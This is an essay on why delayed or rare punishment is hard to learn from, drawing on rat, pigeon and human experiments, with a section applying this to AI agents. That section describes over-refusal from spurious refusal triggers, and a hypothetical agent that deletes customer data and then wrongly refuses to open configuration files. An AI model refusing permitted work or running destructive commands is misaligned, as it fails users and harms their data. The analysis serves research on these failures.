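# Delayed and sparse punishment in animals and people, and what it predicts about learned avoidance in AI

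## Why late or rare punishment is hard to learn from

In the psychology of learning, punishment means an unpleasant outcome that follows a behaviour and makes it less frequent. It is easy to learn from when it comes immediately and every time, but much harder when it comes late or rarely. Suppose a person eats bread, olives, steak, béarnaise sauce and ice cream for dinner and starts vomiting six hours later. The olives had gone bad, but the person blames the sauce, never orders it again, and keeps eating olives.

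In *This Week's Citation Classic*, the psychologist Martin Seligman (1980) recalled eating filet mignon with béarnaise sauce one evening in 1966 and falling ill about six hours later. The sauce tasted foul to him afterwards and still did 13 years later, even though he had learned that stomach flu was going around. The steak and the white plates he ate from never bothered him. Logue's encyclopedia entry *Aversion to Food* adds strong evidence that the food was not to blame: a colleague who had not eaten the steak came down with the same illness, and Seligman's wife, who had eaten it, did not. Psychologists call avoidance of a food or flavour after illness has followed it a conditioned taste aversion. According to Lin, Arthurs and Reilly (2016), in *Conditioned taste aversions*, people can form such aversions even when they know for certain that the food did not make them ill.

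### Conditioning, punishment and avoidance

Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning what leads to harm. In classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, the learner comes to associate a cue with an outcome that happens whatever the learner does. For example, a rat that is shocked after a light comes on will freeze at the light alone after a few repetitions. In instrumental learning, or operant conditioning, the learner's own act produces the outcome, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a shock.

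Punishment belongs to instrumental learning. So does active avoidance, in which an act prevents or ends something unpleasant and therefore becomes more frequent. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, set the two apart with a pair of probabilities: how likely the harm is if the learner acts, and how likely it is if the learner does not. The difference between them is the contingency:

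contingency = p(harm | act) − p(harm | no act)

A positive contingency describes punishment, and a negative one describes active avoidance. At zero, the act makes no difference to the harm, and the learner can usefully learn only which cues in its surroundings predict it. Contingency differs from contiguity, which is closeness in time. If shocks arrive in half of all minutes whether or not a rat presses a lever, the contingency is zero, even though a shock will soon follow many of the presses.

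In a looser, everyday sense, "avoidance" also means staying away from whatever one blames for a harm. It is a false avoidance if the thing blamed did not cause the harm, as in Seligman's case.

The two kinds of learning are rarely easy to tell apart in an experiment, because any shock that follows a lever press also follows the sight of the lever, the smell of the chamber and any light that was on. The rat can associate the shock with the press, the surroundings or both, and it presses less in each case. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues recommend giving the animal two levers that both deliver food and attaching the shock to only one. A rat that has become afraid of the chamber presses both levers less, whereas a rat that has learned what its presses do stops pressing the one that delivers the shock. Fear tends to dominate early in training and fade later, so researchers who run a short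 experiment can mistake it for punishment learning.

Learning about cues can even override the consequences of an act. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes experiments in which a lit key signalled grain to pigeons, which did not have to peck to get it. Of 70 birds, 68 pecked the key anyway. Other researchers then cancelled the grain on every trial in which the bird pecked, so pecking could only reduce the food it received. All ten birds trained under this rule from the start began pecking, and nine continued.

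All of these cases involve credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier events or acts produced a good or bad outcome. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised the problem for machines in 1961, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) restates it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The cook who hears "great dinner!" has a mild form of the problem because, as *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* points out, the praise doesn't identify what to repeat, as praise for the seasoning would.

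### Delay adds suspects, sparseness removes comparisons

Delayed punishment is punishment separated from its cause by time or by other events. The events in between make learning harder than the delay itself does. For a learner that does one thing a minute, a harm that comes within the minute has one candidate cause, and a harm that comes six hours later has 360. If two acts could have caused the harm together, there are also 64,620 pairs to consider. Most of the 360 acts had nothing to do with the harm, and Pignatelli and colleagues see ignoring them as the main challenge of learning from late feedback.

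Repetition can solve much of this problem by giving the learner cases to compare, even though the delay is still six hours. Suppose the bad olives always make the diner ill. On a second evening, the same person eats the bread, the steak and the sauce, and doesn't get ill. That rules out three of the five foods, and a third dinner can decide between the other two.

Sparse punishment rarely follows the act, either because the act rarely causes harm or because few harmful acts are punished, as with a driver who speeds every day and is fined once a year. This leaves few useful comparisons to learn from. Suppose now that the olives cause illness one time in twenty. The diner should then expect to stay well after 95 per cent of dinners with olives, so one such dinner is only weak evidence that the olives are safe. The diner would need dozens of dinners to learn what a single one taught before.

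Pignatelli and colleagues complain that researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward and penalty) often confuse delay with sparseness. Either can occur alone. A poison may act slowly but cause illness every time, while a lever may give an instant shock but only once in a hundred presses. Seligman's illness was both delayed and sparse, since it came hours after the meal and he had only one episode to learn from.

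Rarity as such may not be what hurts. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, make the point with a simple trick. Take a task in which the reward is nearly always zero and add the same constant to the reward at every step. Feedback now arrives all the time, and the task is exactly as hard as before, because the extra feedback does not depend on what the learner does. What matters is how much the learner's acts reveal about the outcome. Arumugam and colleagues measure this as

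I(A; Z | S) = E[ D( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ) ]

where Z is the total reward that follows, s the situation and a the act. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In words: take the spread of outcomes after one particular act, see how far it differs from the spread over all acts in that situation, and average. When the result is close to zero, the task is "information-sparse".

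Suppose a learner chooses equally often between two acts, one harmless and one harmful. If the harmful act brings punishment every time, each trial provides one bit of information about which act is which. If it brings punishment one time in a hundred, each trial provides about 0.005 bits, roughly 200 times less. Even when the first punishment arrives, a learner that has taken a long sequence of acts still has to work out which one led to it.

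### Two ways to get it wrong

A learner punished late or rarely can blame a harmless event or miss the real cause. *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment* treats the first error, misattribution, as an ordinary risk when people don't yet know how the world is structured. Outcomes then "spread to irrelevant states", and people overgeneralise.

Failure to identify the real cause of a punishment has had less attention, perhaps because the only visible sign is that a harmful habit continues. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* studied rats that differed widely in how much punishment deterred them. The most likely explanation was that the insensitive rats had not connected the punished act with the shock. The study found no support for the more obvious explanations, toughness and greed, because how strongly a rat responded to fear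 cues or to reward did not predict whether it would give up the act.

*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* reports a companion experiment in which people played a computer game. Two responses earned points, and one of them also set off a signal followed by a loss of points. The paper attributes insensitivity to punishment to a failure to learn which response causes the loss. A player who hasn't learned this can dislike losing points as much as anyone and still keep choosing the punished response.

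A learner that blames the wrong cause often makes two errors at once, avoiding something harmless and continuing to do what led to the punishment. For example, a diner who blames the sauce for an illness caused by the olives gives up the sauce and keeps eating the olives. Once the learner has an explanation, it also has less reason to look for another.

### How negative feedback reaches an AI agent

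An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. It can receive negative feedback in three ways, and credit assignment is difficult in each for a somewhat different reason.

One way an AI model can learn avoidance is through penalties during reinforcement learning. The model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the training program scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Often each attempt gets only one score, at the end. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that agents' attempts last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites a software-repair set-up that averages about 64. Methods that spread one final score over the whole attempt give a wrong tool call at turn 3 the same penalty as dozens of correct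 actions after it. This closely resembles delayed punishment in animals. Trainers can sometimes remove the delay. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use an automatic rule-checker to penalise the offending action itself, such as a destructive command, but this works only for actions that someone has written a rule against.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it learns to reproduce the pairing. In the simplest version, nothing unpleasant follows anything the model does, so this is closer to classical conditioning than to punishment. Certain words come to predict a refusal, and there is no delay between them. But each refusal applies to a whole request, and most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial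 video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The fraud is the reason to refuse, but "can you help me" and "create a video" can become tied to refusal too. The model may then turn down harmless requests that contain those phrases, which is called over-refusal.

The remaining route uses written notes and leaves the model's internal settings unchanged. In *Reflexion* (2023), an early system of this kind, one model attempts the task, another scores the attempt, and a third turns the record and the score into a short written reflection, which is stored in memory for later attempts. The agent thus states in plain language what it blames for a failure, so anyone can read the diagnosis, but the diagnosis can be wrong. *Honest Lying* (2026) notes that the design assumes the written diagnosis identifies the real cause. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, adds that a sound decision sometimes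 fails by chance, and that a lesson written after such a failure may lead later runs to abandon that decision.

A spurious safety heuristic is a false avoidance that an AI agent follows as if it were a safety rule. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space on a company's server. It opens a configuration file, lists some folders, checks their sizes and runs a clean-up command that deletes customer data. At the end of the attempt it receives one large penalty. From then on it declines to open configuration files, perhaps explaining that they are sensitive. Opening the file did no harm, but it was an unusual step and it came before the penalty. Because the new habit looks like caution, a supervisor could easily approve of it. But the agent now refuses useful work, and it may run the same clean-up command again if it finds the folders another way.

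Trained agents do learn habits of this general type, though the documented ones include doing too much as well as too little. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. When a cue that had accompanied a tool in training appeared in a task that did not need the tool, unnecessary calls rose by as much as 39%. Only agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably learned to respond to the cue rather than to whether the task needed the tool.

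### Three views of how blame gets assigned

Researchers have explained these successes and failures in three main ways.

- **Closeness in time.** Blame falls on whatever happened shortly before the harm, and a fading record of recent events, called an eligibility trace, lets it reach back a little further.
- **Prior expectation.** Learners come to the harm already disposed, by evolution or by experience, to suspect some things more than others, which is why the diner in American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) blames the one new dish on the menu and not a touch of flu.
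- **Causal inference.** Learners work out what the act changes, by comparing how often harm follows it with how often harm comes without it.

Two of the three views have trouble explaining Seligman's dinner. He ate the steak and the sauce at the same sitting, so closeness in time cannot explain why only the sauce came to taste bad to him, and a comparison with his wife and his colleague should have ruled out both foods. Prior expectation explains the dinner better, but one dinner is weak evidence, and the views are compatible. A learner could use recency to pick out possible causes, expectation to rank them, and comparison to rule some out. People appear to use more than one of these processes at once. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* cites evidence that people can learn accurately what causes what, from instruction or by trial and error, and other evidence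 that they credit features of their actions that had no effect on the outcome.

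## The view that blame falls on whatever came just before

In the simplest theory of blame, the learner relies on contiguity alone and needs no idea of how one thing causes another. This often works because thorns, wasps and hot stones hurt at once, so the latest act is usually the right one to blame. An animal that goes by recency also has to remember only the last few seconds. The theory predicts that when harm comes late, the learner will avoid whatever harmless thing it did in the meantime.

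*The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) quotes the behaviourist John Watson, who in 1924 ridiculed the idea that a beating in the evening could cure a child of something he did in the morning. Watson thought a mild rap could work, though, if the parent caught the child in the act. Experiments on animals mostly support his view that delay weakens punishment, but it is less clear why.

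### How much a delay weakens punishment

In 1959 the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats in a shuttlebox, a chamber with two halves, to avoid a shock by crossing to the other half within ten seconds of a signal. Once a rat had crossed in time on 11 trials in a row, Kamin reversed the rule, so that crossing brought a shock and staying put did not. Some rats got the shock immediately, others 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds after crossing, and a control group got no more shocks. Church reports that the longer the delay, the more often the rats crossed before they stopped. Even a shock delayed by 40 seconds had some effect, since those rats stopped crossing considerably sooner than the controls.

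Psychologists call this pattern a delay-of-punishment gradient. Mowrer and Ullman had found something similar in 1945 with rats that had to wait for a three-second buzzer to end before they ate. A rat that ate too soon got a shock 3, 6 or 12 seconds after the buzzer began, and the later the shock, the less often the rats waited. In *Punishment*, Solomon lists further gradients from runways and lever boxes. Warden and Diamond found a gradient in a Y-shaped maze in 1931, but Bevan and Dukes did not find one in 1955.

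Another way to measure the effect of delay is to find how strong a delayed shock must be to work. Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, did this with rats that pressed a lever for a reward. An immediate shock of about 0.20 milliamperes was enough to cut lever pressing substantially, but a shock that came 7, 14 or 28 seconds after the press had to be about 0.50 milliamperes to do the same.

*Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* reports a similar trade-off in rats that worked for sweet food. With no delay, the rats accepted a shock of 0.97 millicoulombs (a unit of electric charge) for the food. When the shock came 12 seconds late, they accepted up to 8.17 millicoulombs. A three-second delay made no significant difference, but with a six-second delay the rats responded about twice as often as they did with immediate shock. With a 12-second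 delay, they responded hardly more often than with a six-second one. In both experiments, most of the measured loss in the punishment's effect happened within the first several seconds of delay.

With dogs, a much smaller difference in timing seemed to matter. Church describes a 1950 experiment in which Lichtenstein taught dogs to eat pellets while restrained in a stock. Ten dogs then got a two-second shock to the foreleg as they began to eat. They stopped eating after 1.7 shocks on average and refused food there on each of the next three days. Three other dogs got the shock when the food appeared, before they began to eat, and they kept eating. However, this second group was small and its shocks did not depend on whether the dogs ate, so timing was not the only difference between the groups.

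The order of events matters as well as the gap between them. Solomon contrasts two ways of combining food and shock in cats. A cat shocked while eating retreats, and after a few repetitions it may starve itself rather than eat there. If the shock comes first and signals that food is available, the same cat may start eating within five seconds. A theory of contiguity therefore has to place the blame on what the learner was already doing when the harm came.

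Some of this may be fear of the whole situation rather than blame for the act. In 1944 Estes gave rats a shock about every 30 seconds while they pressed a lever, but never during or right after a press. According to Church, these rats reduced their pressing about as much as rats that were shocked for every press. Kamin attributed the effect of his 40-second delay to this general fear.

Cohen's figures support the same conclusion. In 1961 Annau and Kamin measured how strong a shock had to be before a signal for it, unrelated to anything the rats did, would stop them from working for food. It took about 0.49 milliamperes. A shock of 0.28 milliamperes was too weak to do this, but it was strong enough to punish a response that produced it. Cohen's rats needed about 0.20 milliamperes when the shock immediately followed the lever press and about 0.50 after a delay of seven seconds or more. The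 second figure is almost exactly the strength at which fear alone stopped Annau and Kamin's rats from working, so at those delays Cohen's rats may not have been learning anything about the lever press.

Kamin's results fit this account less well, because the effect of the shock kept shrinking as the delay grew from 10 to 40 seconds. But his test is hard to interpret, because the rats had learned to cross to avoid the same shock. Solomon points out that punishing an avoidance response with the shock that first established it can temporarily strengthen the response.

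Animals do learn about the act when punishment is prompt. Azrin (1956) gave pigeons shocks while an orange light was on, either for pecking or at times unrelated to pecking, and the birds pecked far less when pecking produced the shocks. In Hunt and Brady (1955), rats that were shocked regardless of what they did crouched and froze, whereas rats that were shocked for pressing a lever started to press and then broke off. But in both experiments, the shocks that depended on the act also reliably came right after it, so the results support contingency as much as contiguity.

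### The eligibility trace

Researchers in reinforcement learning have turned the contiguity theory into a formula. Each act leaves an eligibility trace, which fades by a constant fraction at every step. When harm arrives, each earlier act gets blame in proportion to what remains of its trace:

blame for an act k steps back ∝ (γλ)^k

Here k = 0 is the act under way when the harm arrives. Gamma (γ) and lambda (λ) are numbers between 0 and 1. Gamma sets how much of an outcome's weight remains after each step of delay, and lambda sets how far back blame can reach. With λ at 0, only the current act gets blame. Most algorithms assign blame in proportion to how much the harm differed from the learner's prediction, so a fully predicted harm changes nothing.

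Suppose γλ = 0.9 and the act that caused the harm was 20 steps back. The blame for that act has a weight of 0.9^20, or about 0.12. A harmless act one step back has a weight of 0.9, more than seven times as much. If the learner did something different at each of the last 20 steps, the harmful act gets about 1.5 per cent of the blame and the 19 harmless acts get the rest.

Repetition can correct this mistake. Suppose the harmful act always brings harm 20 steps later, and the learner averages the blame for each act over every time it did that act. The harmful act then averages 0.12. If the bystander act came just before the harm once and never comes near it again, its average is 0.9 after one occasion, 0.45 after two and 0.11 after eight, at which point the learner blames the right act. But if the harmful act brings harm only one time in twenty, its average drops to about 0.006, and the learner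 has to do the bystander act about 150 times before that act's average falls as low. In both cases the correction happens only if the learner keeps doing the bystander act, which it will not do if it avoids acts it blames.

Raising γλ doesn't solve the problem. At 0.5, an act 20 steps before the punishment gets a weight of about a millionth, so the learner effectively misses a cause that far back. At 0.99, the same act gets 0.82 and an act one step back gets 0.99, so the learner blames the real cause almost as much as the latest act, but it also blames everything it did in between. No setting singles out the cause, because the trace weights acts only by how recently they happened.

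The formula also doesn't fit the rat results very well. If a step lasts one second and γλ is 0.9, the trace falls to 0.48 after 7 seconds and 0.05 after 28. With that ninefold drop, rats should need a much stronger shock at a 28-second delay than at a 7-second one, but Cohen's rats needed about 0.50 milliamperes at both. A trace that lasts only a few seconds, plus a general fear that depends little on when the shock comes, would fit better. Neither the trace nor the fear would explain a taste aversion like Seligman's.

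### Superstition in pigeons

If only closeness in time matters, animals should learn from a coincidence as well as from a real cause. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tested this with eight hungry pigeons in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). A clock swung a food hopper into the cage for five seconds every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight developed routines so distinct that two observers could agree on every instance. One bird turned counter-clockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

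Skinner explained the routines as a loop. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does that more often, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. The loop should work best when deliveries are close together, because a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal, and because a long wait allows many unrewarded repetitions. Skinner did find that an interval of 15 seconds was much more effective than one of a minute. Once established, a routine could last long after the food stopped. One bird that had learned to hop from side to side did so more than 10,000 times after Skinner ended the deliveries before it nearly stopped.

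Psychologists call behaviour superstitious when it continues as if it caused an outcome that would happen anyway. Skinner compared his pigeons to card players who have rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists his arm and shoulder after the ball has left his hand.

Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, tested the role of timing more directly. They gave people two buttons. Presses on one earned a reward at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds, and presses on the other never earned anything. Many people kept pressing the useless button, which Catania and Cutts attributed to the rewards that often followed soon after, when the person went back to the first button. When they imposed a delay, so that a press on the first button could not earn a reward until some time after a press on the second, the useless presses became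 less frequent or stopped. Other people, who had the delay from the start, still developed some complex superstitions.

This is better evidence for contiguity than the pigeons' behaviour, because the experimenters changed the timing and the behaviour changed with it. But the pause also meant that pressing the useless button postponed the next reward, so a person who fully understood the consequences would also have stopped. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, add that reward may not have caused the useless presses, since people and animals often produce responses similar to a rewarded one.

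### What the pigeons were really doing

Skinner had described what he saw but published measurements for only one bird. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded 16 kinds of behaviour second by second. Four pigeons got food every 12 seconds, or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds, regardless of what they did. After enough training, each bird's behaviour fell into two parts. Soon after a meal it circled, flapped its wings or wandered along the wall, and these "interim activities" rarely coincided with food. Later it settled into a "terminal response" that lasted until the food came. In nearly every case this was pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

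Some of Skinner's superstitions may therefore have been interim activities, which food hardly ever followed directly. The way pecking developed is an even bigger problem for his account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and this was the behaviour that food most often followed. If closeness in time were enough, this behaviour should have become stronger, but it dropped out abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked at all in the earlier ones, so food could not have accidentally rewarded its pecking before the switch.

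Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested accidental reward under more favorable conditions in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*. They used food to train two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave all four food every 15 seconds regardless of what they did. The trained responses were frequent at first, so food must often have followed them, but they still declined. All four birds took up much the same routine near the feeder wall, bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side and pushing their breasts against the wall. The observer did not know which birds had learned which response.

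Skinner had reported that one pigeon lost its hop when he withheld food and later picked up a different routine. Timberlake and Lucas gave four birds 12 sessions without food, until they mostly stood still. When they brought the food back, the old wall routine returned. In another experiment they fed birds for staying near the wall, which produced no consistent increase in the routine. They also withheld food from four new birds whenever the birds came near the wall, but all four developed the routine anyway. One kept it up even though it lost food by doing so, much like the pigeons in the previous section that pecked a lit key although each peck cancelled their grain. The others reduced it and replaced it with other familiar behaviors, mostly circling or standing off to one side.

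Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food sets off behaviour that pigeons already use to find food. When they put the feeder in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it much as pigeons do when they search the ground for grain. Unlike the other team, they saw almost no pecking under their usual conditions, and they suspect that the breed of pigeon and the length of training explain some of the difference. But in both laboratories, different birds came to behave similarly, whereas accidental pairings of behaviour with food should have given each bird its own routine.

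Later work has mostly contradicted Skinner too. Ingvarsson and Fernandez review several experiments in which pigeons first earned food by pecking a key and then got it free at similar intervals. Pecks still came just before food at the changeover, so contiguity should have maintained them, but in many cases the pigeons almost stopped pecking. Chickens that get free food scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild relatives do when they forage. Ono gave 20 students three levers and rewards unrelated to how they used them, and only three students developed consistent superstitions.

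Closeness in time may still matter. Real consequences did change what Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons did, within limits. But the experiment people most often cite as proof that accidents alone can create a habit now looks more like evidence of how pigeons behave while waiting for food.

### When the event is unpleasant

The superstition experiments so far all used rewards, mostly food for pigeons. By Skinner's logic, harm should work the same way. An animal shocked at random should come to avoid whatever it was doing at the time, and different animals should end up avoiding different things.

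The experiments with Estes's rats, and with those of Hunt and Brady's rats that were shocked regardless of what they did, come close to testing this view. The rats became less active in general. No one reported that each rat gave up a particular harmless act, but the experimenters were mainly counting lever presses and could have missed it. Fear may have the same role here as feeding in Skinner's experiment, because a rat that expects a shock tends to freeze, regardless of what it was doing when the last one came.

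In a 1985 experiment, researchers put rats in cold water and took them out regardless of what they were doing. If accidental relief from the cold strengthens whatever behavior comes just before it, each rat should have developed its own ritual. Instead, the rats settled into stable and predictable patterns. The researchers concluded that the effect of relief depends on the animal's motivational state and its surroundings.

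People may be more prone to this kind of error, at least in what they believe. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe two experiments by Aeschleman and colleagues (2003), who asked some people to keep the word "good" on a computer screen and others to stop the word "bad" from appearing. Nothing the participants did affected the screen. In one experiment the words appeared every six seconds or every six minutes, and in the other every 15 seconds or never. The people most confident they had found a way to control the screen were those trying to prevent "bad" when it rarely or never appeared. In the first experiment, those who saw it only every six minutes also reported significantly more control.

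Closeness to a bad event can't easily explain this, because some of these people never saw one. Every minute without "bad" could have looked like proof that their method worked, and the rarer the word, the more of this proof they had. However, the evidence has a serious weakness because it consists of what people said about their control. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that people who have been given instructions may make up a rule to explain what they see, whether or not reward or punishment has shaped what they do.

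There is good evidence that animals give up an act that promptly harms them, but rather little evidence that they give up a particular harmless act because harm happened to come just after it.

### Expecting a late shock and choosing it anyway

A late punishment can also fail without any misplaced blame. The learner may know exactly what is coming but care less because it is some way off. Economists call this discounting. People discount money when they prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one next year.

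Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, gave ten male and ten female rats a choice between two levers. One delivered a single food pellet. The other delivered three pellets and a mild shock, which came at once in the first part of each session and then 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds late. In the last part there was no shock at all. The rats chose the larger reward more and more often as the shock receded:

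| Shock after the choice | Males choosing three pellets | Females choosing three pellets |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 18% | 9% |
| 4 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 8 seconds | 43% | 33% |
| 12 seconds | 61% | 36% |
| 16 seconds | 79% | 42% |
| No shock | 83% | 45% |

With a 16-second delay, the rats behaved almost as if there were no shock. The figures for females are low partly because three of them avoided the larger reward throughout, even when it was safe. The delay always increased within a session, so some of the change could also come from the rats getting used to the shock.

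Liley and colleagues think the rats had connected the lever with the shock, because the rats moved around less while waiting for a shock than after a safe choice, and rats typically keep still when they expect one. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since three pellets take longer to eat than one and rats move around less while eating.

The researchers then added a light that came on when a rat chose the shocked lever and stayed on until the shock arrived. Both sexes chose that lever less often. The contiguity view can explain this, since the light filled the gap between the choice and the shock. But the light should then have helped most at the longest delays, and Liley and colleagues found no sign that it changed how steeply choices of the shocked lever rose with delay. The light may have worked as a small immediate punishment, unpleasant because it signaled a shock. The rats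 had also had extra training by then, which could account for some of the improvement.

Rats that heavily discounted delayed shocks did not tend to heavily discount delayed rewards. Experiments with monkeys still fit the general pattern, in that unpleasant histamine injections were less effective at deterring them from taking cocaine when the injections were delayed.

Waiting for harm can itself also be unpleasant. Many people would rather have a painful dental appointment this week than next month, and volunteers in one experiment accepted a stronger electric shock to avoid waiting for a weaker one. If dread outweighs discounting, a late punishment could deter more than a prompt one. *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats* (Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher, 2022) reports three experiments that tested dread against discounting. Rats ran through a T-shaped maze in which both arms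 led to a shock and then to food, and only the timing differed.

- **Same food, different shocks.** Food came 21 seconds after the rat entered either arm. The shock came after 1 second in one arm and 20 in the other. Discounting predicts a preference for the late shock and dread a preference for the early one. The rats chose the early shock 55 per cent of the time.
- **Everything early or everything late.** One arm had the shock after 1 second and food after 2, and the other had them after 20 and 21. Dread predicts a preference for the early arm. The rats chose it 52 per cent of the time, which does not differ significantly from chance.
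- **Same shock, different food.** The shock came after 1 second in both arms, and food came after 2 seconds or 21. Both theories predict that the rats will want their food sooner. They chose the later food 55 per cent of the time.

Neither theory fits all three results. Zech and colleagues suggest that a shock makes food that comes soon after it less attractive. In the first and third experiments, the rats preferred the arm with the longer gap between shock and food. In the second, where the gap was the same in both arms, they had no clear preference. This idea might also explain why earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether rats prefer early or late shocks, since some gave the food before the shock and others after. It could explain Liley's results without discounting, if a shock soon after three pellets also makes the pellets less attractive.

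Zech and colleagues proposed this explanation only after seeing the data, and preferences of 55 to 45 are small. Another team, which used longer delays, found that rats did prefer an early shock with early food to a late shock with late food. Solomon's cats also fit the idea poorly, since they ate readily when a shock came just before food. If the explanation is right, though, closeness in time can make an animal avoid something it has no reason to blame. Food that arrives a second after a shock cannot have caused it, and an eligibility trace, which assigns blame only to what came before the harm, would give that food none.

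## The view that prior expectations decide what is blamed

A shock that comes seven seconds after a rat presses a lever is much less effective at stopping the pressing than an immediate one, yet a rat that falls ill hours after a sweet drink will avoid the drink from then on. No single rule about closeness in time explains both results. One possible explanation is that learners start out more inclined to blame some things than others. Most of the evidence for this view comes from taste aversions in rats.

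The research began by accident in the early 1950s, when the psychologist John Garcia was studying the effects of radiation at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco. According to American Scientist, after radiation made his rats sick, they avoided the plastic bottles they had drunk from but drank from glass ones. Garcia guessed that the plastic had given the water a taste. He tested this by letting rats drink saccharin-sweetened water during the radiation, and after one session they avoided it for more than a month. They seldom avoided the compartment where they had fallen ill, although they had been in it the whole time.

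### Tastes for illness, lights and noises for pain

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested this observation in an experiment. Whenever a thirsty rat licked a spout, it got saccharin-flavoured water and set off a flashing light and a clicker. Some rats then became ill from X-rays or from lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Others got a shock to the feet. After several sessions, Garcia and Koelling tested the rats with the taste alone and with the light and clicks alone. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but kept drinking plain water that came with the light and clicks. The shocked rats did the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern selective association.

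Simpler explanations fail because the two groups avoided different cues. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, the shocked rats should also have avoided the taste. If illness were just a harsher punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that people usually cite the experiment for showing that animals associate taste with illness, but it equally shows that they associate pain with what they see and hear.

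Garcia (1981) recalled in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that several journals rejected the paper, and that one reviewer objected that nobody knew how punishment by X-ray worked. Garcia's team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that were shocked avoided pellets based on size, while rats that became ill avoided them based on taste.

The original study had a serious gap. Without control groups, it could not rule out that illness makes a rat wary of any unusual taste for a while, and that shock makes it wary of lights and noises, without the rat learning anything about what came before. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but pass quickly. The wariness was gone within five minutes after a shock and within six hours after lithium.

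Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment that ruled out such wariness as the explanation. Rats licked a spout once for either saccharin or a flash of light, and immediately afterwards got either lithium, which made them ill, or a shock. The next day each rat got the other punishment. Four days later, rats that had fallen ill after saccharin drank almost none of it, and rats that had been shocked after the light almost stopped drinking from the spout that produced it. Neither saccharin followed by shock nor light followed by illness had any effect. Because every rat had received both punishments, only the pairing on the first day could explain the difference.

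This bias is probably inherited, because Domjan and a colleague found it in rat pups one day old, which had had little time to learn it. Adult rats might have learned it from experience, since every meal they eat has a taste and is followed by sensations from the gut. Newborn rats can't yet see or hear, so the researchers used a smooth cardboard floor in place of the light. Illness made the pups avoid only the saccharin, and shock made them avoid only the cardboard. The evidence for the effect now comes from well-controlled experiments, but Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers with the full design, five of them from his own laboratory.

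### Hours between the drink and the illness

In a second paper from 1966, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling gave rats a sweet drink and later injected them with apomorphine, which causes nausea. Garcia recalled that delays of up to 30 minutes hardly weakened the rats' aversion to the drink, and American Scientist reports that rats still learned it when the injection came 75 minutes later.

The following year James Smith and David Roll tested much longer delays. Spector (2019) describes the experiment in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*. Thirsty rats drank saccharin for the first time and were exposed to a few minutes of X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later. A day after the exposure, they could choose between saccharin and plain water for 48 hours. Even the 12-hour group drank somewhat less saccharin than rats given a sham exposure, although that difference was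 only marginally significant. With sugar water, the longest delay that worked was six hours. The effect also occurs without drugs or radiation. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made rats sick by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats learned to avoid saccharin they had drunk up to nine hours earlier.

An eligibility trace that fades by a tenth every second, as in the earlier example, would shrink to about 10^−206 of its original strength after 75 minutes. For a tenth of the trace to survive six hours, it could lose only about 0.01 per cent a second. But a learner whose traces all faded that slowly would blame nearly everything it had done in the past several hours, so if a trace explains taste aversions, that trace must be specific to tastes.

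Garcia held a similar view. He proposed that evolution had given animals a separate "gut defence system" with its own rules, because poisons often take hours to act and an animal may not survive a second dose. Kwok and Boakes (2015), in *Taste Aversion Learning Despite Long Delays*, accept that rats are selective about what they associate with illness, but note that many of the other features Garcia thought unique to taste aversions also occur in ordinary conditioning.

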